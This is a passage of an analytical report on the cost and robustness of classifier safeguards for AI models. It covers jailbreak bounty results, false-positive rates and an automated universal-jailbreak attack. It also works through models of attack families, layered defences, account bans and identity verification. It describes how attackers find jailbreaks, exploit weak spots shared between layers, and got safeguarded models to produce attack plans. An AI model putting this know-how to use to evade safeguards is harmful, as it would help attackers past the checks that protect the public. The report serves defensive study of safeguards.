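| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 360 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 500 |

The final system had the fewest high-risk jailbreaks per attempt, about a quarter of the first generation's rate, but that estimate rests on a single discovery in 198,000 attempts. At the first generation's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The fall in compute is therefore much better established than the gain in robustness.

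Some changes to the tests strengthen the evidence for the newer designs. In the last two rounds, participants received sample questions with the grading criteria, and the maximum reward rose to $35,000. Both should have made the attackers more effective.

The time it took to find a jailbreak did not rise steadily. Four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions against the first generation, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each. The only jailbreak to do so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk jailbreaks took an average of 33 hours against the two separate classifiers, and the only one against the final system took 30 hours.

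Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but people found one in about 3,700 hours in the public challenge. If the final system were as hard to break as the one in that challenge, and discoveries came at random at a constant rate, the chance of finding none in 1,736 hours would still be 63%.

The result also depends on who tests the classifiers. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two separate classifiers, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the software around a classifier can let attacks through, however good the classifier is.

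### Wrongly blocked requests

An increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals is 3,800 more refusals per million requests, while the second generation's 0.05% is 500 per million. On a hypothetical service that handles 100 million harmless requests a day, that would mean 380,000 wrongly blocked requests a day in the first case and 50,000 in the second.

Anthropic describes the change in refusals from the first generation to the second as an 87% drop, but the two figures come from different measurements. The first generation's figure, 0.38 percentage points, comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, too few for statistical significance. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first generation and measured it on real traffic, it refused only 730 requests per million. The second generation refused 500 per million, about 32% fewer. The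 two separate classifiers refused 360 per million, so the final saving in compute may have come with slightly more refusals.

The figure of 500 refusals per million exchanges is an upper limit on mistakes, because some of those requests were presumably harmful. It comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, when the new system scored requests in the background without blocking them. The probe sent about 55,000 of every million exchanges to the larger classifier, and fewer than 1% of those would have been refused.

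### Wider safety margins on Claude Fable 5

False positives became a larger problem with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work that could speed up frontier AI development. When a classifier triggers, a less capable Claude model answers instead. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

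Five percent would be 50,000 sessions per million. This isn't directly comparable to 500 refusals per million requests, because a session can contain many requests and some of the blocks were correct. Switching a user to a weaker model also does less harm than refusing the request. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that far more people were affected.

Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger than for any earlier model. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches harmless material first. At launch, Anthropic also blocked almost all biology requests. A retrained classifier, introduced two months later, triggered about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model.

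New attacks can cause false positives to rise again. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more of them while the company refined its classifiers to respond to new threats. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its classifiers still trigger more often than those on the less capable Opus 5.

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic also moved people from several teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. The 1% figure for compute doesn't include this staff time or the burden on users.

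External testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, though Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reports that a UK government institute had made early progress towards one.

### An automated attack and the response

In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper by researchers including staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported a fully automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

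AISI told both companies before publishing, and both developed defences against this specific attack. AISI doubts that better classifiers would be enough, because a classifier that judges one interaction at a time can't detect a long series of attempts. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. The researchers used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and an ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeated blocks.

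Monitoring of this kind requires the developer to keep records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and shut them down, and that this policy causes real problems with customers. The statement doesn't link the policy to the February attack, but AISI's recommendation would need such records.

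The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Most criminals could not do that today. But the effort required follows the reusable-tool curve in Fruböse and Hetzel's model, so later uses take little work. Hours of human effort are therefore a poor measure of safety against an attacker who already has such a tool.

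### Timings from outside testers

AISI also records how long its own experts take to break each model's safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break, and the second took more than seven hours. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold increase in expert effort for jailbreaks related to biological misuse.

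The increase is real progress, but the two times measure different work. AISI's experts broke the first model with a public attack they already knew, so the 10 minutes cover only the time spent trying it. The second model took them hours of work to break. Davies calls time a rough metric and notes that AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every model it has tested.

Protection also varies within a single model. For one model, AISI needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the improvements to companies' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break without it.

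*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the cost of attacks in dollars. Breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. The test did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it gives only a lower limit on the cost of breaking them.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports that each produced a feasible plan for a physical attack in under 12 hours. The safeguards responded, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but GAO got around them with common techniques. It checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, but GAO says the models assembled it in hours instead of weeks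 or months.

These results are compatible with the 1,736 hours. The plans involved explosives, firearms and drones, which Constitutional Classifiers weren't built to cover, and the tests took place before Fable 5 came out. The results fit Davies's finding that developers protect some subjects much better than others. GAO's time limit also covers producing a whole plan, while Anthropic's and AISI's figures cover the search for a jailbreak that works on many questions. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

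### Why hours withstood are not an exponent

The number of hours a classifier withstands attack isn't enough to calculate a scaling exponent, because it measures only one level of defence and the calculation needs at least two. If nobody breaks the classifier, the number is only a lower limit on the time needed to break it, and it grows just because people keep testing.

Comparing two systems with different designs doesn't show the slope of either one's cost curve. In Cunningham and colleagues' results, moving from the first generation to the exchange classifier raised compute by 50% and cut the rate of high-risk jailbreaks by about half. The two-point formula gives an exponent of about 1.8 for this change. Moving from the first generation to the final system cut compute by 96.5% and the rate of high-risk jailbreaks by about three quarters. The same formula gives −0.39, which would mean that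 using less compute made a classifier safer. In both cases, the team moved to a different cost curve by finding a better design.

AISI reports a 40-fold increase in the effort needed to break the second model, but there is no figure for how much more the developer spent on safeguards. If the developer spent four times as much, attackers' effort rose much faster than spending, as spending to the power of 2.7. If it spent 100 times as much, effort rose more slowly than spending, with an exponent of 0.8.

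To measure an exponent, a developer could train the same classifier on, say, 10, 40 and 160 jailbreak families and have people attack each version. The relation to test would be:

H = h · N^β

Here H is the average number of hours it takes to find a universal jailbreak, N is the number of families in the training data, h is a constant, and β is the exponent. The testers would need similar skills, the same questions and the same pay for every version, and each version would have to refuse the same share of harmless requests. If β were 0.5, covering four times as many families would double H. The developer could also measure the miss rate on families left out of all the training sets, which would give an exponent comparable with the 0.375 for deepfakes.

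The main obstacle to estimating β is the number of discoveries needed. If discoveries come at random, ten against each of two versions that differ fourfold in coverage would give β only to within about ±0.6. With 100 against each, the margin would shrink to about ±0.2. At the final system's rate of one high-risk jailbreak in 1,736 hours, even ten discoveries would take more than 17,000 hours of testing.

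Easier targets would provide data faster. In the public challenge, 339 people passed the first level and only four passed the eighth, so researchers could measure the time needed to get one harmful answer far more precisely than the time needed to get eight. Automated attackers could also make many more attempts than people, each at a known cost. Repeating the tests with each new generation of AI tools would show how quickly the cost of breaking the same classifier falls.

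## Whether defenders keep pace: the measured exponents compared

Researchers have often measured how well a classifier catches new attacks, but rarely how quickly it improves as coverage grows. The table gives the closest figure from each field.

| Domain | What varied | Exponent or nearest measure | Range tested | Error metric | Did attackers adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake images | Generation methods | 0.375 | 11–64 methods | 1 − AUC | No |
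| Deepfake images | Generation methods | 0.244 | 11–64 methods | Equal error rate | No |
| Deepfake images | Sources of real images | 0.476 | 5–32 sources | 1 − AUC | No |
| AI-generated images | Generators of one kind | No exponent; gains flatten beyond about 1,000 | 3–3,333 generators | Average precision | No |
| Deepfake speech | Pooled datasets | About 0.2, from two points | 2–12 datasets | Equal error rate | No |
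| Malware | Families | No exponent | 70–670 families | Accuracy | No |
| Malware | New labels per month | 0.05–0.26, from two points | 50–250 labels | 1 − area under precision-recall curve | No, recorded malware |
| Spam | Messages seen | No exponent; most learning filters improved | 49,086 messages | Miss rate | No, recorded mail |
| Network intrusion | Known or new attack types | No exponent; recall 85% on known types, 22% on new ones | Not varied | Recall | No, but new types came after tuning |
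| Language models | Compute for adversarial training | Slope of attack compute against defence compute is below 1 | Models up to 11.6 billion parameters | Compute for 2% attack success | Yes |
| Repairs after a new jailbreak | Repair method | No exponent; 240-fold cut after one example | Six strategies | Attack success rate | No, altered versions fixed in advance |
| Deployed jailbreak classifiers | Design | No exponent | Four designs | Jailbreaks per attempt, hours | Yes, paid testers |

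Wang and colleagues' measurements for deepfake images are the most useful, because they relate a standard error measure to the number of attack families covered. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* also fits a power law relating error to the number of generators, but it uses its own combined error measure.

The speech figure in the table is a new calculation based on a different experiment in the same paper. When the researchers pooled 12 datasets instead of two, the average equal error rate fell from 8.8% to 3.3%, which gives an exponent of 0.55. But the larger pool included training data from the same collections as eight of the ten test sets. On the other two, the average fell only from 5.8% to 3.9%, which gives an exponent of about 0.22. The individual exponents for those two sets also differ widely, at 0.71 and 0.06. The larger pool also had seven times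 as many hours of speech.

*Community Forensics* (Park and Owens, 2024) tested the widest range of generator counts, training detectors on images from between 3 and 3,333 generators. It used 100,000 training images at each level and repeated each level with ten random sets of generators. All the training generators were latent diffusion models, a common type of image generator, and many were adapted from the same base model, Stable Diffusion. Adding more of them improved detection even of images from other types of generator, but the gains began to flatten beyond about 1,000.

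None of the exponents for coverage reaches 1, and all of them come from tests in which nobody was trying to beat the detector.

### A model of growing attack families

The model below uses these exponents to show what happens when new attack families become cheap to make. The calculation is original to this report.

Suppose attackers create g new families a year, and the defender adds each one to the training data after attackers have used it. After t years, coverage is about N = g · t. The share of attacks that the classifier misses when a new family appears is then:

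E = A · (g · t)^(−α)

If attackers use every new family equally often before the defender covers it, the number of attacks missed each year is proportional to g · E, or:

M = A · g^(1−α) · t^(−α)

As g increases, the classifier can miss more families, but the defender also has more to learn from. At α = 0.375, a tenfold increase in g cuts the share missed to 42% of its former level, but the number missed still grows by a factor of about 4.2 because there are ten times as many new attacks. The defender also has ten times as many families to label.

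The next table repeats the calculation for other exponents. The last two columns cover a defender who builds coverage in advance and an attacker who tests attacks before launching them.

| α | Share missed, g × 10 | Number missed, g × 10 | Coverage needed to hold the number constant | Attacker's cost per success, coverage × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 0.63 | × 6.3 | × 100,000 | × 1.6 |
| 0.375 | × 0.42 | × 4.2 | × 460 | × 2.4 |
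| 0.5 | × 0.32 | × 3.2 | × 100 | × 3.2 |
| 1 | × 0.10 | × 1 | × 10 | × 10 |

The first two result columns compare a g that has always been low with one that has always been high. A sudden rise is worse for the defender, who starts with coverage built up at the old rate. Suppose g rises tenfold after ten years, with α = 0.375. Misses first jump tenfold, then fall to 7.7 times the old level after one year, 5.1 times after five years and 4.1 times after ten. They would take about 460 years to return to the old level.

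### Building coverage in advance

A defender could try to avoid the extra misses by collecting or generating families before attackers use them. If g rises tenfold, the share missed has to fall to a tenth to keep the number of misses constant. That takes 10^(1/α) times the coverage, or about 460 times at α = 0.375. Wang and colleagues collected 102 methods in total and trained on 88 of them. A defender starting from those 88 would need about 41,000.

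In this model, responding faster achieves the same result with much less effort, because the number of misses also depends on how often attackers can use a family before the defender covers it. If the defender noticed and covered each family 4.2 times faster, attackers working at a steady rate would get 4.2 times fewer uses out of it, which would cancel the effect of a tenfold rise in g. Responding faster wouldn't help against an attacker who does all the damage on the first day.

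### The attacker's cost per success

The model so far assumes that attackers launch every family they create. An attacker who can test against the classifier would discard the families it blocks and launch only those that get through. If each new family costs c to develop and has a chance E of getting through, the attacker needs 1/E tries on average. The cost per success is:

c/E = c · N^α / A

At α = 0.375, covering ten times as many methods raises the attacker's cost per success only about 2.4 times. Using Wang and colleagues' constant of 0.618, and 1 − AUC in place of E, the attacker needs about 8.7 tries per success against 88 methods and about 20.6 against 880. If developing a family costs $1,000 (an invented price), the cost per success rises from about $8,700 to $20,600. If AI then cuts the price to $100, the cost per success falls to about $2,060, less than a quarter of the original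 $8,700.

But the defender pays for coverage once, while attackers pay for every success. At a hypothetical $10,000 per method, covering the 792 extra methods would cost the defender $7.9 million. This coverage would add about $11,900 to the cost of each success, so beyond about 670 successes, the attackers' combined extra cost would exceed the defender's. The same coverage is therefore much more useful against many small attackers than against a single determined one.

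Testing also costs money. For example, an attacker may need a new account for every few attempts. If each test costs q, the cost per success becomes (c + q) · N^α / A, which can't fall below q · N^α / A however cheap new families become. With c at $100 and q at $900, the attacker in this example would again pay about $20,600 per success.

Howe and colleagues measured a similar relation between the compute that attackers and defenders spend on language models. Every attack in their main test searched for a weakness in the current version of the model. Attack compute rose more slowly than defence compute at every model size, and more slowly still for unfamiliar attacks. If a defender's spending grows in proportion to coverage, α in the model above corresponds to their slope. If the defender retrains from scratch after every new family, the equivalent slope is α/2. The experiments measure different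 things, but in both cases the attacker's spending rises by a smaller factor than the defender's.

### Three standards of keeping pace

Whether these results count as keeping pace depends on what the defender is trying to hold steady.

Keeping the share of missed attacks constant is the easiest standard to meet. Under a power law, that share depends on coverage and not on the number of attacks, so it doesn't rise when g rises, and it falls if the defender covers the new families. But harm can grow even as the share falls. In the tenfold example, the classifier misses a smaller share of attacks, yet 4.2 times as many succeed.

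If the whole cost of attacks falls tenfold, the share that gets through must also fall tenfold to keep them unprofitable. The coverage gained from ten times as many attack families reduces that share only to 42%.

A defender who covers families only after attackers use them can keep the number of misses from rising if α is at least 1. At exactly 1, a tenfold rise in g produces ten times the coverage and a tenth of the miss rate, so the number of misses stays the same. The measured exponents are well below 1. Even on the test set where Wang and colleagues' detector improved fastest, the two-point exponent was 0.72, at which a tenfold rise in g would almost double the number of misses.

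This is a reasonable standard for a bank or an online platform that can absorb some fraud each year. At the measured exponents, the defender would need more coverage plus a better detector, faster repairs or other safeguards.

**No serious success at all.** This is the standard for a developer trying to prevent help with a biological weapon, where one success could be catastrophic. If α is less than 1, the total number of successes after n families is approximately:

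A · n^(1−α) / (1 − α)

The total number of attack families that get through grows without limit, although each new family is less likely than the last to succeed. With Wang and colleagues' constants, about 17 of the first 100 families would get through, and about 74 of the first 1,000. The total still grows without limit at α = 1, but only logarithmically, and it levels off only if α is greater than 1.

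A very large head start doesn't solve this problem at realistic exponents either. Suppose a developer faces 100 new families a year and will accept an average of one success every ten years. The classifier can then miss only 0.1% of new families, which on the same curve would require covering about 28 million families. With the same constant and an exponent of 1, it would require covering 618.

There may also be a limit to how far coverage can reduce errors. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that every fake-speech detector has an error rate it can't get below, because synthetic speech is becoming more like real speech. If that is right, misses eventually rise in direct proportion to the number of new attacks, and no amount of coverage can meet the strictest standard.

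Classifiers that check a language model's answers may do better because they can catch some jailbreaks from families they haven't covered, but nobody has measured how this changes the exponent.

### Errors at a usable threshold

The central result uses 1 − AUC in place of a miss rate, which makes the defender's position look better than it is. With the equal error rate's exponent of 0.244, a tenfold rise in g multiplies the number missed by 5.7 instead of 4.2. Keeping the number missed constant would take about 12,500 times the coverage.

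A strict limit on false positives makes the gains even smaller, at least at first. If scores for real and fake images follow two bell curves of equal width, Wang and colleagues' results imply that, at a 1% false-positive rate, the detector misses about 87% of fakes with 11 methods and 69% with 64. These estimates, averaged over the study's seven test sets, give an exponent of only about 0.13, so a tenfold rise in g would increase the number missed 7.4 times. But 0.13 is a poor basis for long forecasts, because under the bell-curve assumption miss rates at a fixed false-positive rate don't follow a power law and would fall faster once the detector separated the two groups better.

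Park and Owens's results show how large the difference between measures can be. On their main test set, their best detector ranked fakes above real images very well, with a mean average precision of 0.987, but its fixed threshold gave an accuracy of only 89.2%.

However, coverage may be more valuable than AUC indicates for a defender who does not adjust the threshold. Detectors trained on 1,000 generators outperformed those trained on ten popular ones, and the gap was larger in accuracy than in average precision. Park and Owens suggest that variety helps set the threshold correctly, as it may have done in the speech experiments.

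### Families unlike earlier ones

In the model, the next attack family resembles those already covered as closely as a randomly chosen test family does. If attackers invent a more unusual family, the model underestimates the number of missed attacks.

Guardrails, which are classifiers that screen a language model's inputs or outputs, may perform worse on new prompts than on public benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares their results on both. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored 6.5 points lower on newly written prompts, while Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. The paper notes that some guardrails may have been trained on the public test prompts, which would exaggerate the difference but also make their published scores a poor guide to performance on new attacks.

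Yang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing the same harmful requests with and without jailbreaks. The guardrail LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72 of 100 harmful prompts written in plain language. It did substantially worse when they rewrote the prompts using three types of jailbreak that were missing from its training data. The change of technique therefore accounts for the drop.

*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* describes a similar jump in errors. Errors fell for 42 days while researchers were training detectors, then rose sharply on day 43, when the test introduced new attacks, audio compression and recording conditions. Because these all changed at once, it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the attacks alone.

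A small share of very unusual families can change the result considerably. Suppose the classifier misses 80% of attacks from 5% of new families, however many other families it covers, and the remaining 95% follow Wang and colleagues' curve. If a tenfold rise in g takes coverage from 88 families to 880, the number of missed attacks increases by a factor of 5.8 instead of 4.2. With still more coverage, the unusual families would account for nearly all the misses.

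New techniques don't always defeat a classifier or a safety-trained model. *ARMOR* (2025) describes a language model trained to work out the intent behind a prompt. Its developers removed three jailbreak strategies from the training data, which accounted for 20.7% of the strategy-based examples. The model still resisted those strategies better than two other methods did, and it improved further when the developers added the missing strategies to a library that it consults while answering. Training on intent may reduce the need to cover every technique, though outperforming two other methods doesn't show that the remaining miss rate is low.

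The forecast also depends on which families the defender counts. Park and Owens compared a training set from 4,763 similar generators with one from 19 generators of varied types. The two detectors performed about equally well on commercial generators, although the varied set had fewer than half as many images. Training on both sets worked better than training on either alone. Nearly all of the 4,763 generators seem to add very little, so a forecast that counts near-copies separately in N will overestimate the coverage needed.

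AI may make it easy for attackers to produce thousands of generators or malware programs that look new to an analyst but closely resemble the classifier's training data. In that case, g rises much less than the published counts if it includes only families that affect the classifier's performance.

### Families with few examples

In the model, a family is fully covered as soon as it enters the training data. In practice, the classifier may need many examples, so the model is too favourable to the defender here. In *Multiple Instance Learning for Malware Classification* (2017), almost 70% of missed malware came from families with fewer than 100 training samples. Another 11% was missed because behaviour changed between the training and test samples. If attackers create more families and use each one less, the defender could end up with too few training examples of each.

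Synthetic examples can reduce this problem for jailbreaks. It is less clear how well they work for malware, because a synthetic program also has to behave like the family it imitates.

Adding families can also make a classifier worse at what it already does. Dambra and colleagues found that accuracy on files from the families used in training generally fell as they added more malware families. The power law assumes that training handles the extra data well. If it doesn't, as happened at first in *Venus-DeFakerOne*, the defender will do worse than the curve predicts.

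### Attackers who look for weak spots

The model is also too favourable to the defender when attackers look for weak spots, because Wang and colleagues chose their methods at random. On ForgeryNet, a test set that contains heavily distorted images, the two-point exponent is only 0.19. An attacker who always distorts images in this way would face a classifier that improves much more slowly than average. A tenfold rise in g would then multiply misses by about 6.5, and tenfold coverage would raise the cost per success by only about 55%.

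If attackers can test as much as they like, the share of launched attacks that get through is no longer a useful measure of the classifier. It will be close to 100% at any level of coverage, because attackers never launch attacks from the families the classifier blocks. Better coverage still helps because attackers have to try more families before they find one that works. Developers should therefore measure how much effort it takes to find a successful attack, as well as the miss rate on a fixed test set.

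### Defenders who invent attacks first

The model also leaves out AI's help to defenders, which makes their position look worse than it is. A defender can use AI to invent attacks and add them to the training data before anyone uses them, as in *DARWIN*.

The benefit depends on whether the defender invents the same attack families as the attackers. If AI lets both sides invent ten times as many families and the two sets don't overlap, coverage still grows tenfold and the number missed still rises 4.2 times. To cancel that rise, the defender would have to find and block about 76% of the attackers' new families before the attackers used them. With the exponent for the equal error rate, the share would be about 82%. None of these studies measured the overlap. It could be high if both sides use the same AI models to search for attacks, and low if attackers have better models or keep their methods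 secret.

Defenders can also improve the detector itself. *TwinD* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.956 on 17 generators missing from its training data, and at least 0.888 on every one. On the four closed generators, its AUC was between 0.914 and 0.974. Its average error of 0.044 is about 2.6 times lower than the 0.114 of Wang and colleagues' detector, but the test sets differ, so the improvement could be larger or smaller. Defenders would need a 4.2-fold improvement to offset each tenfold rise in g.

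A higher exponent would help a defender more over time. *UniGADD* (2026) withheld between 3 and 13 image generators from training and tested detectors on the withheld ones. Withholding 13 removed nearly 80% of the training data. Compared with withholding three, it lowered accuracy on unseen generators by 15.1 percentage points for the paper's own detector and by 30.9 for an older one. The newer detector depends less on coverage, which helps a defender with few examples. But it also gained less from each added generator, so it could have a lower exponent and still be the better choice.

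The detector in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* departs even further from the model because it needed no collected deepfakes. But AI may help attackers find techniques that don't produce the flaw this detector relies on.

### How far the curves extend

The coverage needed to keep misses constant depends much more on the exact value of α than the rise in misses does. If α were 0.35 instead of 0.375, a tenfold rise in g would increase misses 4.5 times, and keeping misses constant would require about 720 times the coverage. If α were 0.40, those figures would be 4.0 and about 320. The roughly fourfold rise in misses is therefore fairly robust to small errors in the fit, while the figure of 460 shows only that the required increase in coverage is very large.

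Wang and colleagues' results also cannot support a forecast for 41,000 methods, which is far outside the range of their data. They measured detectors trained on between 11 and 64 randomly chosen methods. They forecast that reaching an equal error rate of 10% would take about 1,100 methods, which is already more than ten times the number they collected.

Park and Owens saw improvement level off beyond 1,000 generators, which suggests that the power law could be too optimistic about large-scale coverage, at least when the new generators are all of one kind. Results from their combined training set suggest that adding a new kind of generator might restart the improvement, but they didn't test how long that would last.

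The supply of useful attack families could also run out. If there are only a few hundred fundamentally different ways to make a convincing fake, a defender could eventually cover nearly all of them, and misses would fall faster than the power law predicts. But in the model, attackers can keep creating g new families every year indefinitely. None of the studies in the table measures how many families remain to be found, so they can't show which of these limits a defender would reach first.

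## Ways to lower the cost of classifier-based AI safeguards

At the exponents measured so far, covering more attack families is an expensive way to reduce harm. A developer can also add layers to lower the miss rate, make each attempt more expensive for attackers, share the cost of finding jailbreaks, or limit the damage when one succeeds.

### Adding layers

A developer can make an attack pass several safeguards instead of one. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how many independent attacks such a stack withstands:

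N = ln(1 − L) / ln(1 − p^n)

In this formula, N is the number of attacks (not coverage), n is the number of layers, p is the chance that an attack gets past a given layer, and L is the accepted risk that at least one attack gets past every layer. The table uses p = 0.1 and L = 0.001. The last column assumes that one attack in 10,000 exploits a weakness that every layer shares.

| Layers | Attacks withstood, independent layers | Attacks withstood, one shared weakness |
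|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 million | 10 |
| 12 | 1 billion | 10 |

If layers fail independently, adding three more cuts the miss rate a thousandfold. At α = 0.375, achieving the same reduction by adding attack families would require 100 million times the coverage. But even a very rare weakness shared by the layers removes almost all of this gain, and adding more layers doesn't restore it.

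Engineers have known for decades that backups tend to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a newer test of code written by language models, in which a majority vote among five models produced less than half the reliability gain that would be expected if their errors were independent.

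Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much errors overlap between safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors had been independent. By Yang's measure, the two judges together were worth about 1.3 independent layers.

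Pairing a judge with a list of fixed rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the rules and a judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. A developer should therefore add a different kind of safeguard rather than another language model, even if the new safeguard is less accurate alone. However, Yang's attackers didn't adapt, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules also missed 52.9% of a set of harmful actions from areas they weren't written to cover.

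Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the whole stack. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule list's misses by 20%. But combinations of three judges had already caught all the additional actions these rules caught, so the stack as a whole caught nothing new.

For two layers that check the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share of attacks that get past both:

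p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' errors. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and ρ is 0.43, the median for pairs of judges under Yang's stricter definition of a miss, then 4.9% of attacks get past both. The second layer therefore cuts misses by about half, compared with 90% if the layers' errors were independent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested seven safeguards against attackers who adapted to each one. A guard classifier cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, another safeguard cut it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. A second type of attack got past the guard classifier 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort.

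Each layer can also block harmless requests. If each layer independently blocks 1% of them, six layers block 5.9% and nine block 8.6%. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the full stack refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from measuring each layer separately. Real stacks with better-chosen thresholds should refuse fewer, but developers still have to measure false positives on the whole stack.

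### Catching attackers while they learn

Lohn's first formula assumes that attackers learn nothing from failure. In another model, they attack one layer until they find a way past it, and that layer then stays broken. If there are n layers and each attempt has a probability p of getting past the current one, attackers fail an average of n(1 − p)/p times before they get through the whole stack. At p = 0.1, that is only 54 failures for six layers and 81 for nine, so extra layers help little unless the defender catches attackers as they try.

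Lohn gives an example with 15 layers that each stop 95% of attempts, and a 5% chance of catching the attacker on each attempt. Against 100,000 attackers, Lohn puts the risk of at least one breach below 5%. This looks far too low, because the calculation gives every attacker the average number of failures. In the underlying model, some attackers get lucky and need far fewer, and these are much more likely to finish before anyone notices. Using the same assumptions but allowing for luck, the chance that one attacker gets through undetected is:

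(p / (p + (1 − p) · d))^n

Here d is the chance of detection on each failed attempt. With this correction, which is original to this report, the risk in Lohn's example is about 99%, and the defender would need 22 layers to get it below 5%.

Better detection greatly reduces an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker has to break six layers one at a time, and each attempt has a 10% chance of breaking a layer, the attacker gets through undetected 11% of the time when 5% of failed attempts are detected. That falls to 0.2% when 20% are detected, and to about once in 28,000 campaigns when 50% are. The defender also has to repair the broken layers after each detection and keep the attacker from returning with a new account.

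### Raising the price of each attempt

Developers can make failed attacks cost money by banning accounts after repeated blocked requests. Suppose an account costs $20 and the developer closes it after 10 blocked requests (both numbers are invented). Each blocked attempt then costs the attacker $2. Anthropic's testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts against its newest published classifier design. At that rate, if nearly every attempt were blocked, an attacker would use about 19,800 accounts and spend about $396,000 to find one such jailbreak.

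Rate limits slow attackers down. If each account could make 100 attempts a day, one account would need more than five years to make 198,000 attempts, while 100 accounts would need about 20 days.

Both measures depend on accounts being hard to get, but organised groups may be able to get many. Forkast reports that Anthropic has publicly alleged attempts involving about 24,000 accounts to copy its models' abilities. That is more accounts than the attacker in this example would need.

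A developer can also charge for blocked requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the company bills for some requests that its classifiers block before the model answers, "to disrupt coordinated attacks". At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a 2,000-token request costs two cents, so 198,000 of them would cost about $4,000, which may discourage a hobbyist but not a well-funded group.

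If blocked requests are billed, honest users also pay for those blocked by mistake. Anthropic therefore charges for these early blocks only in biology, the copying of models and frontier AI development, where its false-positive rates are lowest. It doesn't charge for them in cybersecurity.

Identity checks are a stronger measure, and Anthropic uses them to decide who gets looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers verified security professionals three levels of access:

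| Level | Who can apply | Typical work | Target waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing power grids and similar critical systems | None set |

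Such a programme lets the developer keep strict classifiers for anonymous users without blocking all professional work. An attacker would gain more from taking over a verified account than an ordinary one, so Anthropic requires organisations with more access to meet stricter security standards.

Applicants must show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and generally must let Anthropic retain their data. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in a product he was working on. Claude found one before the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to the wait and the ID check, and finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

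Part of this burden comes from mistakes and part is deliberate. Anthropic classes fixing simple vulnerabilities as benign, so Fable 5's classifiers aren't meant to block it. But the engineer also wanted to know whether published attack code would work against his own services, and Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk because a classifier can't tell who owns the target. A more accurate classifier would fix only the mistakes. The number of engineers who give up matters for judging the policy, but one complaint doesn't show how many do.

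### Sharing reports between developers

Developers can share the cost of finding a jailbreak. Suppose finding one costs $10,000 and repairing each developer's classifier costs $1,000. Five developers working separately would spend $55,000, but if one found the jailbreak and told the others, they would spend $15,000 in total. The other four would also hear about it sooner, which would reduce the damage done before they repair their classifiers.

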